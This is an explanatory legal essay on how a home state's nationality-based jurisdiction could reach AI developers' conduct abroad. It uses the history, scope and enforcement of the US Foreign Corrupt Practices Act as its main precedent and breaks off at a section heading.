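# Nationality-based jurisdiction over AI companies' conduct in other countries

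## Which country's law follows a company abroad

When an American company trains an AI model in a data centre in another country, international law usually allows both countries to regulate the training. The country with the data centre has territorial jurisdiction, the power to regulate what happens at least partly on its soil. The United States has nationality-based jurisdiction, the power to regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Lawyers call the company's own country its home state and the country where it operates the host state. A rule is extraterritorial when it applies to conduct outside the territory of the state that made it.

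The United States could regulate much of what its companies do abroad, but most American statutes do not apply there, for reasons that have more to do with American courts than with international law.

### The grounds for making a rule

Customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding, lets a state regulate something if the state has a "genuine connection" to it. *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*, on the Transnational Litigation Blog, lists six traditional connections, four of which matter for companies.

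Territory is the plainest connection between a state and the conduct it regulates. A foreign-owned factory has to meet the host state's fire code, and a foreign-owned data centre has to meet its electricity rules. The second connection is a substantial effect inside the state. American competition law can apply to foreign manufacturers who meet abroad to fix the prices they will charge American buyers, because the US Supreme Court has read it to cover foreign conduct that was meant to have, and did have, a substantial effect in the United States. The third is nationality. An American who lives in Paris, for example, remains subject to American taxes. The fourth is protection of the state, which covers a short list of acts by foreigners abroad against its security or other basic interests, such as counterfeiting its currency.

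The other two connections, harm to a state's nationals abroad and crimes such as piracy that any state may punish, rarely come up in ordinary business regulation. Market-based jurisdiction, in which a state regulates a foreign company because the company sells, lists its shares or has users there, is best understood as a blend of territory and effects rather than a separate connection.

Nationality seems to have a particular advantage as a ground for rules about how companies develop AI, as opposed to what their products later do. A model trained abroad may have no effect in the United States until somebody uses it there, so the effects ground might not be available until late. The nationality ground applies to the developer from the start.

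The host state keeps its own jurisdiction over the company's conduct there. Such overlaps are common, and customary law has no rule for ranking the two states' claims. The United States could therefore forbid an American developer from doing something the host state requires.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law distinguishes the power to make rules, the power of courts to apply them, and the power to compel obedience. A state may make rules for its nationals anywhere, but it needs another country's consent to send police there to enforce them.

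The Supreme Court's decision in *Blackmer v. United States* (1932) illustrates nationality-based jurisdiction. Harry Blackmer was an American citizen who had moved to France in 1924. The US government wanted him as a witness in a criminal trial in Washington and, under a 1926 statute, had an American consul serve him with two subpoenas in France. Blackmer ignored both. The trial court fined him $30,000 for each and collected the fines from his property in the United States, which it had already seized.

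Blackmer argued that all of this was unconstitutional, and he lost on every point. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that a citizen who lives abroad still owes allegiance to the United States and is bound by the laws it applies to him there. He also wrote that handing Blackmer a notice did not violate any right of the French government. Hughes treated whether a given statute applies to citizens abroad as a question of interpretation, since Congress plainly had the power to make it apply.

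All the compulsion in Blackmer v. United States took place in the United States. Nobody arrested Blackmer in Paris or touched anything he owned in France. He objected that the scheme could only hurt witnesses who had left property at home, and the Court answered that he was liable because of his disobedience, not his property. In practice, though, a home state's power to enforce a duty on a national abroad depends largely on what the national keeps within its reach. It would be easy to enforce such a duty against an AI developer with its executives, bank accounts and main customers in the United States, but not against one that had moved them abroad.

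### How a company gets a nationality

Nobody disputed that Blackmer was a citizen, but a company's nationality is harder to determine. The three main tests are where it was incorporated, where it has its headquarters, and who controls it through ownership.

The leading authority is the *Barcelona Traction* case (International Court of Justice, 1970). Barcelona Traction was incorporated and had its registered office in Canada, and a Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the company's Belgian shareholders. The Court rejected the claim. It reasoned that any wrong had been done to the company, which was legally separate from its shareholders, and that the traditional rule gives the right to complain to the state under whose law the company was incorporated and where it has its registered office. The Court acknowledged that some states protect a company only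 if it meets further conditions, such as being managed in their territory or having a substantial block of shares owned by their nationals, but it found that no such test had won general acceptance.

The case was about diplomatic protection, meaning which state may take up a company's grievance against another state. It did not decide which state may regulate the company, though governments have cited it as if it did. The rule is not entirely settled even for diplomatic protection. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts statements of international law, later proposed an article that also takes into account where a company does substantial business and where its management and financial control are located. Enabulele and Ewere (2013) argue in *Nationality as an essential ingredient of diplomatic protection* that this addition has no adequate support.

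The tests of incorporation, headquarters and ownership can easily disagree. A hypothetical AI developer incorporated in Ireland, with its head office in San Francisco and most of its shares held by Gulf investors, would be Irish by the first test, American by the second, and by the third would belong to whichever Gulf state the investors come from. Even "headquarters" needs a definition. In a 2010 case about which US state a company belongs to, the Supreme Court chose the "nerve center", the place from which a company's officers direct the business. *Supreme Court Adopts Nerve Center Test for Corporate Citizenship* (2010), in Law Journal Newsletters, explains that an office where the board merely holds its meetings does not count. A legislature can avoid some of these problems by using more than one test. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the American ban on bribing foreign officials,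 covers a business that is incorporated in the United States or has its principal place of business there.

Governments are also adding their own tests. *Corporate National Identity* (Milhaupt, Pargendler and Puchniak, 2026) examines disputes over TikTok, Shein, Pirelli and Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. It finds the classical tests increasingly insufficient and identifies two emerging ones. The first is where a company's data is and who has access to it. The second is how much leverage a government has over the company's decisions, regardless of who owns its shares. Both would matter for AI developers, which hold a great deal of data and deal closely with governments.

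Most large companies operate abroad through subsidiaries, which are separate companies that the parent owns or controls. A subsidiary normally has the nationality of the place where it was incorporated because, as the judges in *Barcelona Traction* insisted, a company is legally separate from its shareholders. If the American developer sets up a French company to run its French data centre, the company doing the training is French, even if Americans own every share.

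In June 1982, the United States extended its export controls to companies anywhere in the world that Americans owned or controlled, and to foreign products derived from American technical data. It wanted to stop equipment from reaching a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. The European Community (1982) protested that August. It cited *Barcelona Traction* to argue that American companies' European subsidiaries were European, and argued that goods and technology have no nationality. It also pointed out that American courts would refuse to enforce a comparable foreign order against an American licensee.

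The Community was arguing its own side of a dispute, and it stretched a judgment about diplomatic protection to support its case. Its argument is still informative because it treated nationality as one of only two generally accepted grounds of jurisdiction. It accepted that the United States could regulate American companies, but objected to how the United States defined them. An American rule that claimed jurisdiction over every model trained abroad on American chips would probably meet much the same objection.

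A less provocative option for a home state is to require the parent company, which is indisputably its national, to control what its subsidiaries do. *Sovereignty-plus in the Era of Interdependence*, a paper on how states can regulate multinationals, suggests that this may be the best approach until states agree on a division of labour. Courts can also disregard a company's separate identity in exceptional cases, and the judges in *Barcelona Traction* gave the evasion of legal requirements as one accepted reason. A foreign subsidiary that existed only to escape a rule on AI training would be an obvious candidate.

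### Why American statutes usually stop at the border

Blackmer lost partly because Congress had written a statute expressly for Americans abroad. Congress usually doesn't do this, and American courts then apply the presumption against extraterritoriality, which means they read a federal statute as covering only the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. The presumption is about two centuries old, but its modern version comes from two cases.

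In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), foreign investors who had bought shares on a foreign exchange sued under the main American law against securities fraud. Some of the alleged deception had taken place in Florida. The Supreme Court held that the law did not apply abroad because nothing in it showed that Congress meant it to. The investors lost because the justices also reasoned that the Florida conduct did not make the case domestic, since the law's "focus" was the purchase or sale of shares, which had happened in Australia.

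*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) turned this reasoning into a standard test. A court first looks for a clear, affirmative indication that the statute applies abroad, which need not be an express statement from Congress. If it finds none, it identifies the statute's focus and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. The European Community had sued the tobacco company under the American racketeering law, alleging that it laundered drug money through cigarette sales. That law does not mention foreign conduct, but it incorporates a list of other crimes, some of which, such as money laundering by US nationals, expressly apply abroad. The Court found this indication clear enough for the criminal provisions, but held, by four votes to three, that private plaintiffs could recover only for injuries suffered in the United States.

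The test became stricter in 2023, when the Court decided the trademark case *Abitron* by five votes to four. According to *Throwback Thursday* (2026), a retrospective on the Transnational Litigation Blog, the Court held that harm in the United States is not enough when Congress has given no sign that a law applies abroad. Some of the relevant conduct must also happen in the United States.

If Congress required safety tests for large training runs without mentioning geography, a court following these precedents would probably hold that the statute does not cover a run in a foreign data centre, even if the developer is American and the model later causes harm in the United States. The government could reply that the executives made the relevant decisions in California, and it might win because the concept of "focus" is flexible. *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon*, an article in the Virginia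 Law Review, discusses a similar criticism by the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer, that Congress has to be emphatic about foreign reach while judges are free to choose which domestic contacts count. A legislature that wants to regulate training abroad would do better to say so in the statute.

In 1991 Congress extended the federal ban on employment discrimination to American citizens working in foreign countries. The amendment covers foreign employers only if an American company controls them, and it excuses discrimination that the host country's law requires. An AI statute could include the same control test and exception for host-country law.

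Judges cannot be expected to fill the gap either. For decades, foreign victims of human rights abuses sued companies in American courts under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law. Between 2013 and 2021 the Supreme Court used the presumption against applying US law abroad to restrict those suits, as Debevoise's *Supreme Court Narrows Liability Under the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) describes. It went further in June 2026, in a case brought by twelve Chinese nationals and one US citizen who accused the US technology company Cisco of helping the Chinese government persecute the Falun Gong religious movement. The Court held that federal judges have no authority to create new claims under the statute. The ruling largely ends such suits, according to *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.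 A new federal duty on AI companies for their conduct abroad would have to come from Congress.

All of this concerns federal statutes. US states decide the reach of their own laws differently, and while some apply a similar presumption, others have rejected one. This matters for AI because several American statutes on frontier developers are state laws.

### Whether a rule must also be reasonable

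The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which courts often consult though they are not binding. Its *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* took the position that even a state with a recognised ground for regulating, such as nationality, could not do so where it would be unreasonable. The factors included the activity's link to the regulating state's territory, the nationality of the person regulated, how far other states regulated the same activity, people's justified expectations, and the likelihood of conflict with another state's rules. If two states' rules conflicted, each state was supposed to weigh both states' interests and give way if the other's was clearly greater.

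The Institute dropped this as a statement of international law in the next edition, the Restatement (Fourth), because it found too little evidence that states behave this way out of legal obligation. Some American courts still hold back out of respect for other states, but they disagree about when to do so. The federal appeals court in New York dismisses some securities claims as "predominantly foreign" even when the transaction took place in the United States, while the appeals courts in Boston and San Francisco do not dismiss claims on that ground.

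The old factors for judging when a state should apply its law abroad are still a fair guide to what other governments are likely to resent. *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (De la Torre, 2016) argues that American courts should apply them to bribery cases with only a thin connection to the United States. A state's rule for its own AI companies would do well on the nationality factor, but at first it would do badly on another, the extent to which other states regulate the same conduct. That can change, as it did with bribery. The United States banned foreign bribery in 1977, when companies from many other countries could still deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. Twenty years later, it and thirty-three other countries concluded a treaty against the practice. Bribery law is the precedent examined here because it began as one state's rule for its own companies and became a shared one,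 and because there is a long record of what happened to the companies that were bound by it first.

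## How the US ban on foreign bribery was made and whom it reaches

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act came out of Watergate, the scandal that drove President Nixon from office in 1974. Investigators tracing illegal corporate donations to his re-election campaign found that large American companies kept secret cash funds, and that some of this money had gone to foreign politicians. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took an interest because the companies had hidden the funds from their shareholders.

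No American statute then dealt specifically with bribing foreign officials, so the SEC relied on the law requiring listed companies to give investors accurate information. It invited companies to investigate themselves and disclose what they found, and let them expect gentler treatment if they did. The SEC reported in 1976 that 95 companies had revealed improper payments abroad and that 14 injunctions had followed, according to a timeline by Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication. More companies came forward later, and the House Commerce Committee's *International Anti-Bribery and Fair Competition Act of 1998*, a report on amendments to the eventual bribery ban, put the total at over 400 companies and more than $300 million in questionable or illegal payments.

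Two companies attracted particular attention: United Brands, the world's largest banana producer, and the aircraft maker Lockheed. Wirz's *Bribery Beyond Borders*, a history of the statute, describes how Stanley Sporkin, the SEC's head of enforcement, called in an investigator in February 1975, the day after United Brands' chief executive killed himself. A bribe in Honduras came to light. Lockheed had paid officeholders in several countries. JD Supra's *The Origins of the FCPA* records that a former Japanese prime minister was indicted in August 1976 for accepting $1.7 million. The Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016) recounts that a court later convicted the former prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka.

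### Why Congress bound American companies

Senator Frank Church of Idaho, who led a Senate investigation of multinational companies, thought Lockheed's payments were helping the communist side in the Cold War. Italy's Communist Party was gaining votes, and Church argued that this was largely because Italians believed it was the only party that wasn't corrupt. Corporate Compliance Insights quotes him as saying that the communist bloc "chortles with glee at the sight of corrupt capitalism." The State Department also opposed the payments, arguing that they could weaken American foreign policy. Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, who shared the concern, sponsored the bills that became the FCPA.

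The argument depends on the briber's nationality. If a French aircraft maker had bribed an Italian minister, it might have harmed Italy just as much, but it would have embarrassed France rather than the United States. Congress could therefore hope to prevent most of the damage to American foreign policy by stopping American companies, without waiting for other countries to act.

The commercial case against bribery, by contrast, supports a rule that binds everybody. *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, the Justice Department and SEC's handbook on the statute, opens with passages from Congress in 1977, including a House complaint that bribery sends business to companies too inefficient to compete on price, quality or service. This is equally true of a German company's bribe. If the rule binds only some competitors, the others can go on bribing and may win the contracts.

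In *A Resolution to Protect the Ability of the United States to Trade* (1975), the Senate Finance Committee warned that outlawing bribery by American companies while neglecting their foreign competitors would not serve American trading interests. It wanted the government to pursue the subject in international trade negotiations instead. The witnesses it cited in support included Lockheed's chairman, Daniel Haughton, who had an obvious interest in the outcome, though that does not make the argument wrong.

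Politicians also disagreed about whether to ban the payments or only require companies to disclose them. President Ford's administration proposed that companies report foreign payments to the Commerce Department. The SEC Historical Society's *Landmark Corporate Governance Reforms* quotes Jimmy Carter, then running against Ford, objecting that this would let companies bribe as long as they reported it. In 1976 the Senate rejected an amendment by Church, 58 to 29, and passed a bill by Proxmire, 86 to 0. The bill died in a House committee because the accounting industry opposed it and the session was nearly over. Carter won the election, backed criminal penalties, and signed the FCPA on December 19, 1977. Wirz calls it the first attempt by any country to criminalise bribery outside its borders.

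The final statute combined a criminal ban with accounting provisions, which require companies to keep accurate records and internal controls. The accounting provisions continued what the SEC had been doing for investors, and they apply only to companies under its jurisdiction. The ban applies to those companies and to American businesses generally. The FCPA has therefore never been based purely on nationality, since it covered some foreign companies from the beginning through the securities market, even though the foreign-policy argument was about Americans.

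### What a prosecutor has to prove

The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* contains the current text of the ban. Its elements are:

1. The defendant is a person or company that the statute covers.
2. The defendant's conduct has the connection to the United States that the statute requires for that kind of defendant.
3. The defendant acted corruptly, which courts take to mean with the intention of wrongfully influencing the recipient.
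4. The conduct furthered an offer, promise, authorisation or payment of money or anything else of value.
5. The intended recipient was a foreign official, a foreign political party or one of its officials, or a candidate for foreign office. A payment to anyone else counts if the defendant knew that some of it would go to one of these.
6. The purpose was to influence an official decision, to make the recipient breach a duty, to secure an improper advantage, or to have the recipient put pressure on a government.
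7. The defendant wanted to obtain or keep business, or to direct it to somebody.

A company can commit the offence without paying anything, because an offer or promise is enough. The bribe also need not succeed.

The FCPA's definition of "foreign official" includes employees of a government's "instrumentality", which can be a state-owned company. Congress added officials of public international organisations in 1998, and a 2002 executive order designated the European Union's institutions as such organisations. The official who takes the bribe commits no offence under the FCPA.

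The business requirement covers more than bribes to win contracts. In *United States v. Kay* (2004), the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that a company's bribe to a customs officer to reduce its import duties can meet the requirement if the lower costs help the company obtain or retain business.

The rule on intermediaries matters most in practice, since companies seldom bribe officials directly. A defendant "knows" that an intermediary will pass money on if they are aware of a high probability of it, unless they actually believe otherwise. An executive who deliberately avoids asking what a consultant's very large commission is for can therefore be guilty. The 1977 version also covered companies that merely had "reason to know", a phrase Congress removed in 1988.

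The ban does not cover small payments to speed up routine actions, such as issuing a visa or connecting a telephone line, but decisions about awarding business never count as routine. A defendant also escapes liability by showing that the payment was lawful under the host country's written laws, or that it was a reasonable expense directly related to demonstrating a product or carrying out a contract, such as an official's travel costs. The first defence is only a modest concession to the host state, because a local custom of paying officials does not count unless it is written into law.

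A company that is unsure about a planned payment can ask the Justice Department for an opinion. The department has 30 days to answer, and if it approves, a court presumes that the payment complied with the statute.

The ban itself sets a fine of up to $2 million for a company. An individual who violates it willfully faces a fine of up to $100,000, up to five years in prison, or both. General federal sentencing law allows much larger fines, of up to twice the gain or loss from the crime. The company may not pay an individual's fine.

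### Whom the ban covers

In 1977 Congress applied the ban to two groups, issuers and domestic concerns. It added a rule for everyone else in 1998.

An issuer is a company of any nationality that has securities registered under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 or must file reports with the SEC under that law. Many foreign companies become issuers through American depositary receipts, which are dollar-traded certificates that an American bank issues against foreign shares it holds. A foreign company that lists its receipts on an American exchange must register them with the SEC, and the FCPA then applies to it. Receipts that trade only off the exchanges usually do not make a company an issuer, because the SEC exempts most such companies from registration. This is market-based jurisdiction, since the statute applies to foreign companies that sought access to American investors.

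A domestic concern is a US citizen, national or resident, or a business that is organised under American law or has its principal place of business in the United States. Congress also considered a test of ownership but left it out. The House of Representatives' *Foreign Corrupt Practices* (1977), the report in which members of both chambers settled the final text, records that the House had wanted to cover companies owned or controlled by Americans, including foreign subsidiaries.

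For both groups, the ban also covers officers, directors, employees and agents, and shareholders who act on the company's behalf. These people can be foreign.

The 1998 rule is territorial. It covers foreign people and companies that are neither issuers nor domestic concerns, but only if they do something to further a bribe while in the United States. Prosecutors have sometimes argued that a foreigner abroad meets this condition by causing a bank transfer to pass through New York. Few courts have examined the theory, because most companies settle. In 2011, a trial judge in Washington rejected a similar argument and acquitted a British defendant of a charge based on a package he had sent from Britain to the United States.

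### The link to interstate commerce

The 1977 ban was limited even for Americans. Issuers and domestic concerns violated it only if they used the mails or some "means or instrumentality of interstate commerce" to further the bribe. Congress often includes such a condition in criminal statutes because much of its constitutional authority comes from its power over commerce.

The condition is easy to meet, because interstate commerce includes communication between a foreign country and any American state. A phone call from Paris to Chicago is enough if it helps the scheme along, and the money need not pass through the United States. In *SEC v. Straub* (2013), the SEC accused three executives of Magyar Telekom, a Hungarian company with depositary receipts listed in New York, of bribing officials in Macedonia. A federal trial judge in New York let the case go ahead on the basis of e-mails the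 executives had sent from abroad, which had passed through or been stored on American servers.

The condition still left a gap, because the ban would not have applied to an American executive who flew from Geneva to Lagos and handed a minister cash from a Swiss account, if he had no contact with the United States during the scheme.

Congress's *International Anti-Bribery and Fair Competition Act of 1998* (1998) closed most of this gap and brought American law into line with the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention. The Senate Banking Committee's *The International Anti-Bribery Act of 1998* (1998) records that the committee approved its version by 18 votes to 0. Under the heading "alternative jurisdiction", the amended statute forbids a "United States person" to take any corrupt step abroad that furthers a bribe, whether or not the person uses interstate commerce. Jurisdiction under this provision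 depends only on nationality, and the text is explicit enough to overcome the American courts' presumption against applying statutes abroad.

But the new clause does not cover every domestic concern. "United States person" means a US national or a business organised under American law. The definition omits businesses that merely have their headquarters in the United States, and it omits foreign citizens who live there. The parallel clause for issuers is limited in the same way, to issuers organised under American law and to the United States persons who work for them or act on their behalf. The statute therefore treats defendants differently according to how American they are:

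| Defendant | Link to the United States that the ban requires |
|---|---|
| US citizen or national | None |
| Company organised under US law, listed or not | None |
| Foreign-incorporated company with its headquarters in the US | Use of the mails or interstate commerce |
| Foreign citizen resident in the US | Use of the mails or interstate commerce |
| Foreign company that is an issuer | Use of the mails or interstate commerce |
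| Any other foreign person or company | An act while in US territory |

The hypothetical AI developer from the previous section, incorporated in Ireland and run from San Francisco, would be in the third row. This would usually make little difference, because a company run from San Francisco can hardly arrange anything important without an e-mail to or from California. It would matter if, say, the staff of its Singapore office planned and paid a bribe entirely on their own. The gap is small but looks avoidable. An AI statute that borrowed the 1998 clause should probably use the broader definition of a domestic concern, because otherwise developers could escape part of the duty by incorporating abroad.

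### Foreign subsidiaries

The members of Congress who settled the 1977 text deliberately left foreign subsidiaries out of the ban, citing the "inherent jurisdictional, enforcement, and diplomatic difficulties" of including them. The European protest over the Soviet gas pipeline controls five years later suggests that their diplomatic concern was justified.

A subsidiary organised abroad is therefore not a domestic concern, even if an American company owns all of it. The ban covers it directly only if it is itself an issuer, has its principal place of business in the United States, or acts on American soil. Congress did not want companies to use foreign subsidiaries to evade the ban, so its members added that a company that bribes "indirectly through any person or entity" would itself be liable. They also stated that American citizens, nationals and residents who work for a foreign subsidiary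 remain personally liable.

The government reaches the American parent by three routes.

The ban reaches a parent company most simply when the parent itself takes part in a subsidiary's bribery. It covers authorising a bribe and paying an intermediary while knowing that the money will reach an official, so a parent that approves its subsidiary's bribe, or knowingly funds it, has committed the offence.

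The second route is agency. If a subsidiary is its parent's agent, the law treats what the subsidiary does and knows as the parent's own, and the parent can be liable even if nobody at head office knew of the bribe. Mondaq's *Second Edition of the DOJ/SEC FCPA Resource Guide*, a critical commentary, contrasts this with the narrower position that a parent is liable only if it "authorized, directed, or controlled" the unlawful activity. A senior Justice Department official seemed to retreat from the broader theory in December 2019, but the government kept it in the 2020 edition of its guide. The test in the guide is how much control the parent has in general and how much it had over the transaction in question. Ownership alone does not make a subsidiary an agent. But a parent normally has considerable control over its subsidiary, and companies cannot be sure how much is too much. The theory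 may even give a parent a reason to supervise less closely, which is the opposite of what Congress wanted.

The third route is the accounting provisions. They require issuers to keep records that reflect their transactions accurately "in reasonable detail", and to maintain internal controls that give reasonable assurance that staff spend money only as management has authorised. Because a parent combines its subsidiaries' accounts with its own, a subsidiary that records a bribe as a consulting fee also makes the parent's books false. The SEC can then bring a civil case against the parent without proving that it knew about the bribe, or even that anyone paid one. Criminal liability is limited to people who knowingly falsify records or evade controls.

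A parent that holds more than 50 percent of the voting power in another company must ensure that the company's books and controls meet the standard. Under a provision that Congress added in 1988, a parent with 50 percent or less only has to use its influence in good faith to get the company to meet it, as far as is reasonable given circumstances such as the size of its stake and the host country's laws and business practices. In 1977 the House had proposed a similar dividing line for deciding which foreign companies the ban itself covered, but the Senate would not accept it. Foreign companies therefore stay outside the ban even when an American parent holds a majority of the votes.

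This seems a sensible compromise, and it drew far less protest than the pipeline controls did. Its main weakness is that the accounting provisions apply only to issuers. A privately held American company can have a subsidiary with badly kept books and no internal accounting controls without violating the FCPA, as long as the company isn't involved in any bribery.

### The limit in *United States v. Hoskins*

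Lawrence Hoskins, a British executive, worked in Paris for Alstom, a French maker of power equipment. Alstom's American subsidiary in Connecticut hired two consultants to bribe officials in Indonesia so that it would win a $118 million contract to build a power plant there. Prosecutors alleged that Hoskins helped approve the consultants and authorise their payments, knowing what the money was for. He was in frequent contact with people in the United States about the scheme but did not travel there while it was going on.

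Hoskins was a foreigner acting abroad, and he worked for a different subsidiary from the one in Connecticut. Prosecutors therefore charged him with conspiring with the American subsidiary and aiding its offence. The law normally allows this. A getaway driver is guilty of the bank robbery without having threatened a teller, and people can usually be guilty of conspiring to commit a crime that they could not commit alone.

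In *United States v. Hoskins* (2018), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, rejected the conspiracy charge. It relied on an exception for cases where Congress intended to leave a class of people unpunished. The statute provides for almost every combination of nationality, location and relationship to an American company, and the judges concluded that Congress had left out the remaining one on purpose. The legislative history supported this conclusion. The Senate's first draft had relied on conspiracy law to reach individuals. In March 1977, Treasury Secretary Michael Blumenthal urged Congress to specify whom the bill covered and to protect foreign citizens, and senators then listed the people who could be liable. The court did not think prosecutors should be able to undo that choice by adding a conspiracy charge.

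The government could still try to prove that Hoskins was the American subsidiary's agent. A jury convicted him on all seven FCPA counts in 2019, but the trial judge set those convictions aside, and the Second Circuit agreed with her in *United States v. Hoskins* (2022), with one of the three judges dissenting in part. An agent, in the ordinary legal sense that both sides accepted, acts on behalf of a principal who controls the work. Executives at the American subsidiary had made the final decisions about the consultants, and Hoskins had followed their instructions. But the court found no proof of control, because those executives could not dismiss him, reassign him or change his pay, and Alstom's procedures required them to get his approval for the consulting agreements.

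The jury had also convicted him of money laundering, and those convictions and his 15-month prison sentence stood. Money laundering has its own jurisdictional rules, and payments in the scheme had gone from Connecticut to Maryland and then to Indonesia. A foreigner whom the FCPA does not reach may therefore still be liable under other American laws if the money passes through the United States.

Not all courts accept the 2018 ruling. In *United States v. Firtash* (2019), a federal trial judge in Chicago declined to dismiss conspiracy charges against Dmitry Firtash, a Ukrainian businessman accused of plotting to bribe Indian officials for mining rights. Firtash made the same argument as Hoskins, but the judge was bound by precedents of the appeals court in Chicago, which takes a narrower view of when Congress has exempted a class of people from conspiracy law. The Supreme Court has not settled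 the disagreement, so whether a foreigner can be guilty of conspiring to violate the FCPA may depend on where in the United States prosecutors bring the case.

The earlier decision shows that if a similar statute for AI companies carefully lists the people it covers, a court may infer that Congress meant to exempt everyone else. A legislature that wants to reach a foreign executive who helps an American developer break the rules should therefore include accomplices explicitly.

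### One bribe, several possible defendants

Suppose an American company sells equipment for data centres. It is incorporated in Delaware, has its headquarters in Texas and is listed in New York. Its wholly owned French subsidiary wants a contract with a ministry in Senegal and hires a local agent for a commission of €500,000. The agent gives €200,000 of it to the official who awards the contract. The subsidiary's sales director, a French citizen in Paris, knows that the agent will pay the official, and she records the commission as market research. The money moves in euros between French and Senegalese banks. Nobody in Texas knows about the bribe.

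The FCPA's ban does not cover the agent or the sales director. Both are foreigners who never entered the United States, and they worked for a company that is neither an issuer nor a domestic concern. A conspiracy charge against them would probably fail even in Chicago, because no issuer or domestic concern took part in the bribery.

The ban also does not cover the subsidiary, which is organised and run in France and has registered no securities in the United States. If the subsidiary had paid in dollars through a New York bank, prosecutors might have argued that it acted in the United States.

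The parent is an issuer organised under American law, so the ban applies to its conduct anywhere, even without a link to interstate commerce. But nobody at the parent authorised the bribe or knew of it, so prosecutors would have to show that the subsidiary was acting as the parent's agent. They would look at who approved the bid and the hiring of the Senegalese agent. If the parent in Texas left such decisions to the subsidiary in Paris, the bribery charge would probably fail.

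The accounting provisions are a much greater danger to the parent. It owns all of the subsidiary, its consolidated books include €500,000 of fictitious market research, and its controls did not stop a large commission from being paid under a false description. The SEC could bring a civil case on these facts alone. If the parent owned only 40 percent of the subsidiary, it could defend itself by showing that it had tried in good faith to get the subsidiary to adopt proper controls. If the parent were privately held, the accounting provisions would not apply.

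The ban itself would apply if the facts were slightly different. If the sales director were an American citizen, she would be personally guilty, even though everything happened in France and Senegal. If a vice president in Texas had approved the commission knowing its purpose, both the vice president and the parent would be guilty. If the parent were incorporated in Ireland and unlisted, but still run from Texas, prosecutors would need to show a use of interstate commerce to convict it, and the vice president's e-mail to Paris would qualify.

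If a French competitor with no American owner, stock listing or employees had paid the bribe in euros, the FCPA would not have applied to anyone involved, and the American company would have lost the contract.

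## Whether acting alone cost American companies business

For twenty years after Congress passed the FCPA, an American company that lost a contract because a French competitor paid a bribe could complain only to its own government. No other country specifically outlawed bribing foreign officials, and many subsidised it. In 1996, more than half the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, treated foreign bribes as tax-deductible business expenses, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Transnational Bribery*, a chapter of the US government's export strategy.

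American companies said from the start that the law cost them contracts. Economists disagree about whether it did. The government enforced the law so rarely that a large loss would be surprising.

### Forty cases in twenty years

Brewster (2017) reports in *Enforcing the FCPA* that the Justice Department and the SEC together brought 40 FCPA cases between 1977 and 1996. In at least half of those years they brought two or fewer.

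Most of the penalties were small. Kenny International paid a $50,000 fine under a 1979 plea agreement. The ten largest penalties of the period totaled about $103 million, and two companies paid nine-tenths of that. General Electric paid $68.5 million in 1992, and Lockheed, whose bribes had helped prompt the statute, paid $25 million in 1994. The third largest penalty was $4 million and the tenth was $250,000.

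Hardly any company had reason to expect a penalty, but the General Electric case shows that the law could hurt a company that prosecutors did pursue. They alleged that General Electric had paid $11 million in bribes to sell aircraft engines to the Israeli government, in a deal that brought in $300 million. The penalty was about six times the bribes and almost a quarter of the revenue.

Brewster thinks neglect is a better explanation for the small number of cases than companies having stopped bribing, though the number alone doesn't prove it. Only a few prosecutors in the Justice Department worked on FCPA cases, and the evidence was usually in countries whose governments had no interest in handing it over. Officials in the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, were openly sceptical of the statute and worried about the trade deficit. Cases multiplied within a few years once the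 agencies made them a priority in the late 1990s, which suggests that there had been plenty of bribery to find.

### What companies said they had lost

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed a random sample of 250 companies from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 1,000 largest American industrial firms. GAO's *Impact Of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act On U.S. Business* (1981) reports that more than 30 percent of the respondents with foreign business said they had lost some of it because of the act. Most respondents reported little or no effect. Of those from the top 500, 42 percent reported losses, compared with 25 percent of those from the second 500.

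Respondents expected aircraft makers and construction firms to suffer most, so GAO also wrote to 45 leading companies in those industries. Of the 28 that replied, about 15 (54 percent) said the act had hurt their overseas business. This result is plausible because these industries sell large projects to governments.

The survey collected opinions and did not require companies to identify a lost contract or show why they had lost it. Many respondents also wanted Congress to change the law. In February 1980, the SEC had asked the public for evidence of the act's effects. Only 14 replied, though most of them said that American firms were giving up foreign business because the act was ambiguous.

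Almost all of the companies that reported a decline said the act had discouraged foreign buyers and agents from dealing with them, and about 45 percent said it had limited the number of countries where they did business. These answers suggest that the companies lost business more because they and their customers avoided each other than because competitors won contracts with bribes.

Some costs had nothing to do with foreign rivals, because the accounting provisions required listed companies to keep records and controls even if they sold nothing abroad. About 55 percent of respondents thought complying with these provisions had cost more than it was worth. Half of that group said it had raised their accounting and auditing costs by 11 to 35 percent, and another 22 percent reported a larger increase.

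In its 1996 export strategy, the government reported that since mid-1994 it had learned of significant allegations of foreign bribery in 139 international contracts worth $64 billion. Officials estimated that American firms had lost 36 of these, worth about $11 billion, and suspected that the true total was much larger. But the administration was campaigning for a treaty against bribery, the allegations were unproven, and nobody could know whether the American bidders would have won an honest competition. The $11 billion, lost over about two years, was less than 1 percent of American exports, which were then roughly $800 billion a year.

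Even when a company does lose a contract, the country may lose less than the company. Rose-Ackerman and Hunt (2012), in *Transparency and Business Advantage*, point out that a company can usually move its business elsewhere. If it loses a project that cannot move, such as an oilfield, Americans can still buy the oil on the world market. This seems right for most industries, but less so for makers of large aircraft, which have few possible customers and lose years of spare-parts sales along with the contract.

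### One bidder bound, or both

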